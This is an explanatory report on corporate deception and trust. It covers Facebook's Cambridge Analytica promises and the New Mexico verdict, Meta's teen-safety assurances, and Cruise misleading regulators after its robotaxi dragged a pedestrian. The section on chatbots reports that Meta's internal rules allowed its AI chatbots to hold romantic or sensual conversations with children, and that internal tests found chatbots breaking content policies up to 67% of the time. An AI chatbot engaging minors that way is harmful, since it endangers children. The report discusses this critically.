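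Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported it, and demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data. It did not tell the affected users. PwC's next report covered the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's controls had worked effectively throughout. The FTC later released a heavily redacted version, so it is unclear what Facebook had told PwC about the harvest.

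### The promise of March 2018

Newspapers in Britain and the United States reported the full scale of the harvest on 17 March 2018. Facebook first said that calling the episode a data breach was "completely false", because nobody had broken into its systems and the quiz-takers had agreed to share their data. Within days Zuckerberg was apologising, and in April he told Congress, "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry." He said the company had taken too narrow a view of its responsibilities, which amounts to admitting a competence violation. Kim and colleagues' students were most forgiving when a careless fault was followed by an apology, as it was here, but Zuckerberg may simply have been saying what he believed.

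With its apology, Facebook promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and notify everyone affected, according to *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026). Outsiders could see some of this happen, as Facebook announced about 200 suspended apps in May 2018 and tens of thousands, linked to about 400 developers, by September 2019. But those were the company's own totals, and outsiders could not tell how many apps it should have suspended.

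The promise to notify people was even harder to check. Users who heard nothing could not tell whether every app had behaved well, Facebook had not looked, or Facebook had found misuse and not told them. Facebook also resisted giving the results to regulators. When Massachusetts asked for the names of suspect apps, the company argued that its records were confidential because lawyers had run the investigation. In 2021, the state's highest court accepted only part of that argument.

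### A second order, and a claim that Meta broke it too

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order, mainly by misleading users about their control over their data. On the same day Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the risk of data misuse. It did not admit wrongdoing in either settlement.

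Under the new FTC order, which took effect in 2020, assessors had to gather and test evidence themselves and could no longer rely primarily on what management told them. The order also allowed the FTC to remove an assessor, barred Facebook from misleading one, and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully with this order too. It said the new assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme, so the stronger assessments did identify problems. The FTC also accused Meta of giving some developers access to data it had promised to cut off. In 2018 Facebook had said that an app would lose access to a user's data if the user had not opened it for three months. In 2020 Facebook disclosed that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive some data after the three-month limit, and said it had fixed the fault as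 soon as it found it. Meta called the FTC's action a "political stunt" and sued to stop it. The lapse Facebook admitted looks like a competence violation, while the FTC's broader claim that Meta broke the order was an allegation rather than a finding.

### The investigation before a jury

Until 2026 the public record on Cambridge Analytica consisted largely of settlements. Kint's *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (2026) lists several, including $725 million for users in a class action and $459 million for 46 states and two territories. The $459 million was part of a much larger agreement about child safety. New Mexico, which sued in 2021, refused to join the other states and became the only state to take the claims to trial, according to ABC News' *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* (2026).

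A former employee told jurors that Facebook's promised investigation had been weakened by executives' anger over its cost and by pressure to finish, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. A technology expert testified that Facebook had closed its inquiries into dubious developers without acting, according to Law360's *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*.

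Jurors also watched a deposition that Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer until 2022, had recorded in August 2025. She said she did not know whether Facebook had verified developers' identities between 2012 and 2018, checked who owned their apps, or made them say how they would use the data. *Sandberg said 'I don't know' to 6 Facebook app-vetting gaps, video shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gibson Dunn, the law firm that helped Facebook with the investigation, listed the same gaps in its own review. Sandberg's answers suggest that a senior executive's confident assurance can be poor evidence even when the executive is not hiding anything, because the executive may not know the facts. The answers do not prove that the checks were missing, and Sandberg was not a defendant.

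A Meta vice president testified that the criticisms from Gibson Dunn and Sandberg came from a lack of understanding, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*. Dane Butswinkas, a lawyer for the company, told jurors that Meta had investigated suspicious apps after the scandal and had greatly improved its safeguards since the state sued. He said the state had found only two data breaches in five years of looking, and asked jurors how many other Cambridge Analyticas they had heard about.

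His question is fair, but Facebook itself had promised to find the other cases and announce them. If it looked half-heartedly or kept its results private, outsiders would have heard of few cases even if there were many. Kint points to an internal report on the investigation, which Meta had fought to keep sealed. It emerged in a lawsuit five years after the promise and showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia and Iran had had access to user data. Access does not prove misuse, and Kint, who runs a trade association of online publishers, is not neutral. Still, a user in 2018 would have expected the investigation to make this sort of information public.

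On 25 September 2026 the jury found 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its executives wilfully deceptive and cleared the company on the other three. The deceptive statements fell into five categories: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the site's rules, and the promised investigation. The jury also found one "unconscionable" practice in each category, meaning that Facebook took grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors rejected the state's case on some claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

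*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that when Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty on 21 October, he found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. It had notified the users of only two apps out of thousands, although apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. That is about three times the 350,000 residents the state estimates were affected by the Cambridge Analytica harvest. The judge also quoted an email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should have a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

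### A promise of repair as a new safety claim

A company can break a promise without having lied, for example if it sincerely promises an investigation and later runs out of money or patience. The employees' warnings matter because a company that repeats a promise after learning it cannot keep it is misstating what it knows. The jury therefore treated Facebook's statements about the investigation as deceptions separate from anything it had said about privacy before the scandal.

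A listener should count them separately too. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, one documented deception cut confidence in a developer's honesty from 90% to 31%. A second deception of the same kind would cut it to about 2% if it were independent of the first. The two are unlikely to be fully independent when the same executives are involved, so the real drop should be smaller. But a broken promise of repair also discredits the means by which the company would normally recover trust. After the verdict, another offer by Facebook to investigate itself would be much less credible than its offer after the first violation.

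The verdict is firmer evidence than the FTC settlements because it is a court finding. But it concerns statements made between 2010 and 2021 and does not establish how Meta treats data now.

### How the jury reached 43,899,720

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. The jury based its count on the potential audience for each statement. It used roughly the population of New Mexico for a statement in a major news outlet, and an estimate of Facebook's users in the state for one on the company's own channels. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) takes these figures from the verdict form.

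| Where the statement appeared | Deceptive statements | Violations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 |
| Company channels | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 |
| Both | 26 | | 43,899,720 |

Nine of the 26 statements concerned the response to Cambridge Analytica, and they account for over 18.1 million violations, more than any other category. That total is possible only if eight of the nine appeared in major news outlets, so the category is the largest partly because the press reported Facebook's promises widely. Its size does not show that the broken promises were worse than the other deceptions.

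Judge Mathew calculated the maximum penalty at $219.5 billion and reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. If the penalty is divided evenly among the violations, the statements about the investigation account for about $10.4 billion, twice what Meta paid in 2019 for the entire FTC case.

In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the penalty is most vulnerable on the method of counting, because the state did not have to prove that any particular person saw or relied on a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University thought there was a lot of duplicate counting, since the same resident could count as deceived 26 times. By contrast, the jury in New Mexico's separate child-safety case against Meta found 75,000 violations.

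The state answers that Facebook addressed these statements to everyone. That seems a reasonable measure of how many people the deception reached, but a poor one of how many it fooled, which the verdict does not establish.

### Meta's defence and the expected appeal

Meta maintains that it does not sell user data, and says the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed. After the verdict, the company said its platforms are forums for free expression that it has a constitutional right to manage as it thinks best. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, called the lawsuit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech" and said Meta was confident it would win on appeal.

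Meta's lawyers had asked Judge Mathew for a penalty of no more than $3.45 billion, while the state had requested $35 billion to $40 billion. They argued that a much larger sum than they proposed would violate state and federal bans on excessive fines. In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026), they wrote that a penalty on the scale the state wanted would make businesses "flee New Mexico in droves".

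In late October Meta was expected to appeal against both the verdict and the penalty. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, thought an appeal could take three or four years, during which the debt grows by 15% a year. A court could cut the penalty sharply if it decided that the jury should have counted only people who saw the statements, but all 26 findings of deception could still stand. A successful challenge to the verdict would matter more for judging Meta's credibility, because it would remove the best evidence that Facebook's statements about the investigation were deceptive.

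### Whether users and advertisers left

Facebook's annual reports don't suggest that people stopped believing the company in 2018 and acted on it, since both users and revenue grew. Daily users rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later and 1.66 billion at the end of 2019. Revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, rose from about $41 billion in 2017 to $56 billion in 2018 and $71 billion in 2019. A few advertisers, including Mozilla and the German bank Commerzbank, paused their spending in the spring of 2018, but too few to show in the totals.

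Growth elsewhere may hide some losses in the United States and Canada, where daily users barely increased during 2018. Facebook already reached so many people there, though, that growth would have slowed anyway. In a mid-2018 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of American adults on Facebook said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 54% said they had changed their privacy settings. Those who deleted the app may have kept their accounts, and the survey did not establish how many people had acted because of the scandal.

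Staying on Facebook is also weak evidence of trust. In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, participants who distrusted their partner could keep their $6. A Facebook user who leaves loses contact with friends who stay, and many users may have kept using the site even though they disbelieved the company. Advertisers had even less reason to leave, because the promises were about users' data and advertisers were buying access to those users.

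Facebook's shares fell by almost a fifth in the days after the story broke, but recovered within two months. Schuettler reports that Meta's shares rose by 2% when Judge Mathew announced the $25 billion penalty. The rise doesn't necessarily mean investors thought the case was trivial, since they knew the state had asked for at least $35 billion and Meta was due to report its earnings the same day.

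Most of the direct cost has come from enforcement. The FTC, SEC, class-action and multistate payments total about $6.3 billion, or five to six weeks of profit at the 2025 rate of about $60 billion a year (Fortune, 2026). The New Mexico penalty would equal about five months of profit if it stands in full. A company that expected only the earlier payments could have concluded that keeping the promise properly was not worth the money.

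Regulators have changed their behaviour more than users have. In 2012 the FTC accepted assessments based on management's assertions, but in 2019 it ruled out assessments that relied primarily on such assertions. New Mexico now wants the court to appoint an independent monitor. Judge Mathew postponed that decision when he set the penalty, and The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) reports that he asked for further written arguments first.

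## Meta's assurances about children, from Instagram to AI chatbots

While Facebook was making promises about users' data, it also assured parents and legislators that Instagram was safe for teenagers. Two former employees, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, later disclosed internal research that made those assurances look selective. In March 2026 a jury found that the company, by then called Meta, had deceived the public about children's safety. Meta had meanwhile begun giving similar assurances about AI chatbots, and officials had to decide how much to believe them.

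### The research Haugen disclosed

In March 2021 Zuckerberg told a House committee that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. That August two senators asked Facebook for its own research on young users. The company sent a six-page reply that did not include the studies, saying it kept such research confidential so that staff could speak frankly.

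Haugen, a product manager, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left, and *The Wall Street Journal* published some of their findings in September 2021. On a March 2020 slide, researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The newspaper found that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited the research.

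Facebook did not dispute that the documents were genuine, but it objected to the newspaper's interpretation. It said some of the studies involved only about 40 teenagers. In one survey covering 12 problems, body image was the only one where more of the affected girls said Instagram made it worse than said Instagram made it better. These points are reasonable, and such a survey records what girls believe about the app's effects, which may differ from its actual effects.

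Zuckerberg's answer to Congress was also true, but it was misleading because it left out unfavourable results that nobody outside the company knew existed. The leaked documents establish what the researchers had written. Haugen also claimed that executives chose profit over children's safety, but that was her own testimony about their motives.

### Two ways to count bullying

Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 to advise Instagram after someone sent his daughter explicit photographs. In 2021 he helped run a survey that asked more than 237,000 Instagram users about their experiences in the previous week. According to *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case*, an article in Daily Citizen, an advocacy group's news site, one in three respondents aged 13 to 15 had witnessed bullying, one in ten had been bullied and one in five had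 seen explicit images.

Meta publicly reported that bullying made up five or six of every 10,000 views of Instagram content in the third quarter of 2021. That figure and Béjar's can both be right. Suppose a teenager looks at 100 posts a day, or 700 a week, and each has a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules on bullying. The chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is 1 − 0.9995<sup>700</sup>, or about 30%. The close match with the survey is partly luck, because users decided for themselves what counted as bullying in the survey, while Meta's report counted only violations of its rules.

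Meta has defended itself on similar grounds, saying that user surveys and counts of views measure different things and that it acts on both. But a parent who wants to know whether a child will encounter bullying needs the survey figure, and Meta's report gave the one based on views. Béjar sent his findings to Zuckerberg in October 2021 and says he never got a reply. He has since testified to the Senate and in two trials, so Meta's lawyers have had the chance to cross-examine him.

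### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The state alleged that Meta had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees and outside experts, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements. The jury also found that Meta had unfairly exploited children's inexperience, Fortune (2026) reported.

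Jurors found 37,500 violations of each of two provisions of the state's consumer law and judged them deliberate, according to Quartz. The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation. One juror said the count reflected the jury's estimate of how many teenagers in the state might have been affected. The state had wanted about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users. The penalty per violation was almost nine times the average in the later privacy case, though the total in that case was far larger.

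Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal. In a statement, the company said it had been "transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors" and was confident in its record of protecting teenagers (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

### The judge's order of August 2026

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the case without a jury. On 6 August he found that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance in New Mexico, meaning they interfered with rights the whole community shares, such as public health and safety. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund, mostly for treating young people, bringing the total to $942 million.

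PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the internal documents used as evidence of what Meta knew. In a 2019 test, staff found that 26% of the people Facebook recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the friend-suggestion feature was responsible for 80% of the improper connections between adults and minors. In response to the state's case, Meta's lawyers argued in part that teenagers get around its safety tools.

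Under the order, Meta must limit New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month on the two platforms combined, stop most notifications to them overnight and during school hours, and hide like counts by default. It must also show users screens about its safety features. The state must approve these screens first, which gives it an unusual chance to review some of Meta's assurances before the public sees them.

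Teenagers and parents can check on a phone whether Meta is meeting some of these duties, since they would see a notification that arrived at 11 p.m. Checking other duties depends on figures that Meta supplies. For example, Meta must report how much child sexual abuse material it detects and improve that detection rate by at least 5% within five years. A low starting figure would make the target easier to reach.

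The state had also asked for a child safety monitor with power to investigate, paid by Meta for at least five years (Fortune, 2026). In *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*, Salvatore (2026) reports a Meta compliance executive's testimony that a monitor would only slow the development of new safety features. The judge refused the request for a different reason. He had compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution, and he thought the monitor would go beyond measuring pollution to deciding what the factory could make.

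Instead, Meta must file its own compliance reports with the court twice a year. The court therefore relies largely on the word of a company that a jury had just found deceptive, although misleading a judge is riskier than misleading the public. The measures also had no deadline (PBS, 2026), and an appeal could suspend the five-year period.

### A settlement that depends partly on rivals

Twenty days later Meta settled similar claims by 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories, during the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. The states had accused it of misleading the public about the risks to young users, designing features that encouraged compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

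The settlement is weaker evidence of deception than the New Mexico verdict. Virginia's attorney general said Meta had "intentionally deceived the public", according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), but the settlement contains no such finding. In June, however, the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial because the two sides disagreed about facts that a jury would have to decide, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports.

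The settlement's headline figure of $17.1 billion is a maximum. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and the remaining $5 billion or so depends on Meta's rivals accepting what the settlement calls "substantively equivalent obligations" (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The rivals would have to limit teenagers' daily use, block them at night and check ages more reliably. They would also have to pay, although accounts differ on whether YouTube and TikTok would each owe about $5.3 billion or split that sum. If they agree, Meta will pay the rest of its $17.1 billion and tighten its own limits.

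A clause like this makes commercial sense even for a company that cares nothing about teenagers, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram may open TikTok instead. In an open letter, Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join it and described the settlement as building on its "longstanding efforts" to support teens. The technology newsletter Platformer replied that Meta had signed under extreme pressure. The letter is therefore weak evidence that Meta's priorities have changed, although teenagers might still benefit if TikTok and YouTube agreed.

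Meta will pay the guaranteed money over ten years, and the total equals about ten weeks of its 2025 profit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has since approved the settlement, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

### How the auditor works

The settlement also bars Meta from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features. A similar ban in the FTC's 2012 privacy order did not prevent further charges. An independent auditor may make the new ban more effective.

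A bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices chooses the auditor together with Meta. The settlement requires a "mutually approved" candidate, so either side can reject a candidate. That gives the states more say than the FTC had over Facebook's privacy assessor in 2012, but Meta can reject an auditor it considers too aggressive.

Once appointed, the auditor can question Meta's staff and examine its systems, including the "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications" needed to judge compliance. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice, the auditor assesses both whether Meta has installed the new features and whether they work. PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy programme were much narrower.

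The auditor has access only to material that is not legally privileged. Meta could claim privilege for sensitive research on teenagers, as it did in Massachusetts for its app investigation, with partial success.

The auditor reports to the committee and can raise concerns with it directly. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding". For example, an auditor might advise Meta to replace a poor age check, and Meta could decline. The attorneys general could then ask a court to enforce the settlement, but they would have to show that Meta had broken one of its terms, not just declined a recommendation.

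Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, welcomed the independent check but objected that the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Parents are therefore unlikely to see the data behind the auditor's conclusions. For example, if the auditor found that Instagram's age checks missed a fifth of 12-year-olds, parents might learn only that the checks needed improvement.

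Two measures would only partly address Allen's concern. The public will get summaries of the findings, as JURIST notes, but a summary can leave out the figure a parent most needs. Meta has also promised to set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. However, users who consent may differ from those who do not. Parents would mostly be trusting the attorneys general to read the full reports closely, which is still better than having to trust Meta.

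| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Jury verdict and judge's findings | Agreement without admission |
| Payment | $942 million | About $12 billion, up to $17.1 billion |
| Time limit for teenagers | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day |
| Who reports on compliance | Meta | Independent auditor |
| What the public can see | Meta's reports to the court | Summaries of the auditor's findings |
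| Duration | 5 years | 10 years for most duties, 5 for the auditor |

Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the settlement weaker than his state's order. It looks stronger on outside checking, though. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, found that whistleblowers and others regarded the auditor as a key element, and that New Mexico had not won anything similar in court. But most of Meta's duties last five years longer than the audits. Unless the parties extend the audits, the states will have to find another way to check Meta's compliance in those five years.

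### Rules for chatbots that talk to children

In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests "manufactured" and unrepresentative of how people used the product, but it added safeguards.

In August 2025, Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document on what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story carried by Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualised children.

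Meta presented the rules as a drafting error, in effect admitting to a competence violation. Such an error is possible in a document of more than 200 pages. But Reuters reported that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so several departments whose job was to catch the mistake would have had to miss it. Meta's confirmation of what the rules said does not establish whether the people who approved them had noticed the passages.

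Within weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off private chats with AI characters. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready. Outsiders can check the suspension more easily than the training, because anyone with a teenager's account can see whether the characters are gone. But this would not show how many children had registered as adults.

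Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness at the trial, cited internal tests in which chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta replied that, because of those results, it never launched the product it was testing. If so, its safety process worked as it should. Either way, Meta knew from the tests how badly such chatbots could fail.

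### How officials received the new assurances

The day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light", and demanded that the company preserve its records and hand over documents to Congress (Hawley, 2025). His objection to the timing would apply even to a company with an otherwise clean record, because a retraction made after a journalist's question is little evidence of what the company would have done unprompted.

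Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots and young people in September 2023. In a new letter, he cited that exchange and complained that Meta had still failed to address serious questions about the chatbots' effects on mental health. He accused Meta of ignoring a warning rather than of lying.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had acted too slowly, and added, "Lesson learned." Many of their states were already suing Meta over Instagram, but the lesson they stated was about their own slowness, and they applied it to every company that received the letter.

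In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies, including OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children. The agency compelled answers rather than relying on voluntary assurances, but it did so for companies with very different records. It had responded more directly to Meta's past record in May 2023, when it proposed to bar the company from profiting from minors' data and an FTC official said Facebook had "repeatedly violated its privacy promises".

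Judge Biedscheid made the closest connection between Instagram and the chatbots. He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial arguing that teenagers get round its safety tools, and had then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as intended. He used Meta's record as evidence of what it should have foreseen, much as American courts admit past wrongs to prove knowledge but not character. He then ordered Meta to prohibit romantic or sexualised chats between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta had already promised to train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, but breaking that promise in New Mexico would now also violate a court order.

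## Cruise: an autonomous-car developer that misled its regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), needed permits from California to carry passengers, whereas Meta could keep running Instagram while courts and regulators argued over its statements. Cruise lost its permits 22 days after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, partly because its staff had briefed regulators on the crash without mentioning the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving a federal agency a false report, and a month later GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

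### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane in front of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car then started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it finally stopped.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how its staff had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission. Exponent calculated that the woman landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

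The dragging, however, happened because the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

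### What Cruise told the press

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a video that contradicted these reports, and it set out to correct them. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". That stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, according to Exponent's timings.

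The staff did not know this when they wrote the line, but Quinn Emanuel found that the news spread quickly inside the company. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided to leave Cruise's public statement unchanged. One employee described them as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

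The "complete stop" line began as an honest mistake at midnight but had become misleading by morning. Staff kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of the line. Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had told its regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

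### A video left to speak for itself

Cruise's staff did plan to show regulators the dragging. At each briefing, they intended to play a 45-second video that included it and to answer any questions.

| Who | What happened on 3 October | When they got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The video failed before the dragging, and staff did not mention it | That afternoon |
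| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The two sides dispute which footage Cruise showed, but staff did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Staff described the crash by telephone without the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly, and officials noticed the movement and asked about it | At the meeting |

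Before the NHTSA call, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes of the preparatory meeting. The team had prepared an answer about it but did not give it because nobody at NHTSA asked. Less than three hours later, Cruise sent the agency the full video. It then filed a written crash report that omitted the dragging, although the rules required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report said he had not known about the dragging, but he had sent the draft for approval to the lawyer who had called it the biggest issue. A week later, Cruise wrote in a second report that there were no updates. It disclosed the movement in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

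Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise usually briefed regulators by showing them a video and waiting for questions. On this occasion, executives were also preoccupied with the press, many staff had an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and no one was in charge of making sure that officials knew the facts. Some of the people giving the briefings had not watched the full video.

This method leaves the listener to work out what is missing. The city officials could do so because they saw the car move, but officials who saw a frozen screen or only heard a summary had no reason to ask whether the car had driven on with someone underneath.

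### Why California suspended the permits

A car that misjudges a collision is evidence of a competence violation. Cruise also committed an integrity violation when its staff knew about the dragging and let regulators keep believing that the car had simply stopped. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which halted Cruise's commercial service on 24 October, gave a separate ground for each. The first was that the cars were not safe for the public, and the second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

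In a companion order covering driverless tests, the California DMV (2023) also explained that the omission was itself a danger because it "hinders the ability of the department to effectively and timely evaluate" the cars' safety. Officials had learned of the dragging from another agency and could not tell how many other incidents they had misunderstood. At the time, they were deciding whether Cruise could expand its fleet.

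The law lets the DMV suspend a permit immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and a company's request for a hearing does not delay the suspension. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set end date, and Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. The DMV might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone, so the case does not show how much more lenient it would have been if Cruise had been candid.

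Cruise first denied the DMV's account. CalMatters (2023) reported that a spokesperson said staff had shown the DMV "the complete video multiple times", but that the Highway Patrol, whose officers had also attended the meeting, supported the DMV. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to, but a forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive, and one of Cruise's own attendees agreed with the DMV. Even if Cruise was right about the video, its staff had not told the DMV about the dragging.

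On the day of the suspension, Cruise published a blog post saying it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission had waited 15 days for a full account. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called the post misleading and ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished. The ruling added that a company can break the commission's honesty rule by leaving out essential facts, even if it did not intend to mislead.

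Cruise's conduct could have harmed other developers too. The San Francisco City Attorney (2023) welcomed the suspension and repeated the city's call for the commission to reverse its decision to allow unlimited expansion of driverless cars.

### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel reported that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video and showed it to city officials on the first day, which a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to do. But staff recalled hearing that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. That remark does not prove a plan to mislead, but it suggests that someone knew the DMV had missed something important and chose not to point it out.

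The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Their clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a law scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the investigators quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's.

Ten months later Cruise made a more damaging admission. It accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a criminal charge while a company keeps certain promises. It is the firmest evidence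 of an integrity violation in the case, but it covers the written federal report and not the meetings in California.

### The penalties and the duties attached to them

| Date | Outcome | Payment | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Settlement with the utilities commission | $112,500 | Collision reports to the commission and NHTSA |
| September 2024 | NHTSA consent order | $1.5 million | Corrective action plan, regular reports and quarterly meetings for two years, with an optional third |
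| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 | Safety compliance programme, cooperation and annual reports for three years |

The state fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it should not pay more. The commission had cited a law allowing up to $100,000 per offence, and Fortune (2023) had reported a possible penalty of around $1.5 million. SFist (2024) reported that regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

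The Products Liability Law Reporter notes that Cruise maintained in the NHTSA case that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith. Less than two months later, Cruise admitted the criminal charge over one of the reports at issue in that case.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million. GM's robotaxi business lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, or roughly $2.1 million every seven hours. The suspension cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer sell driverless rides in its main market.

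### The attempt to return

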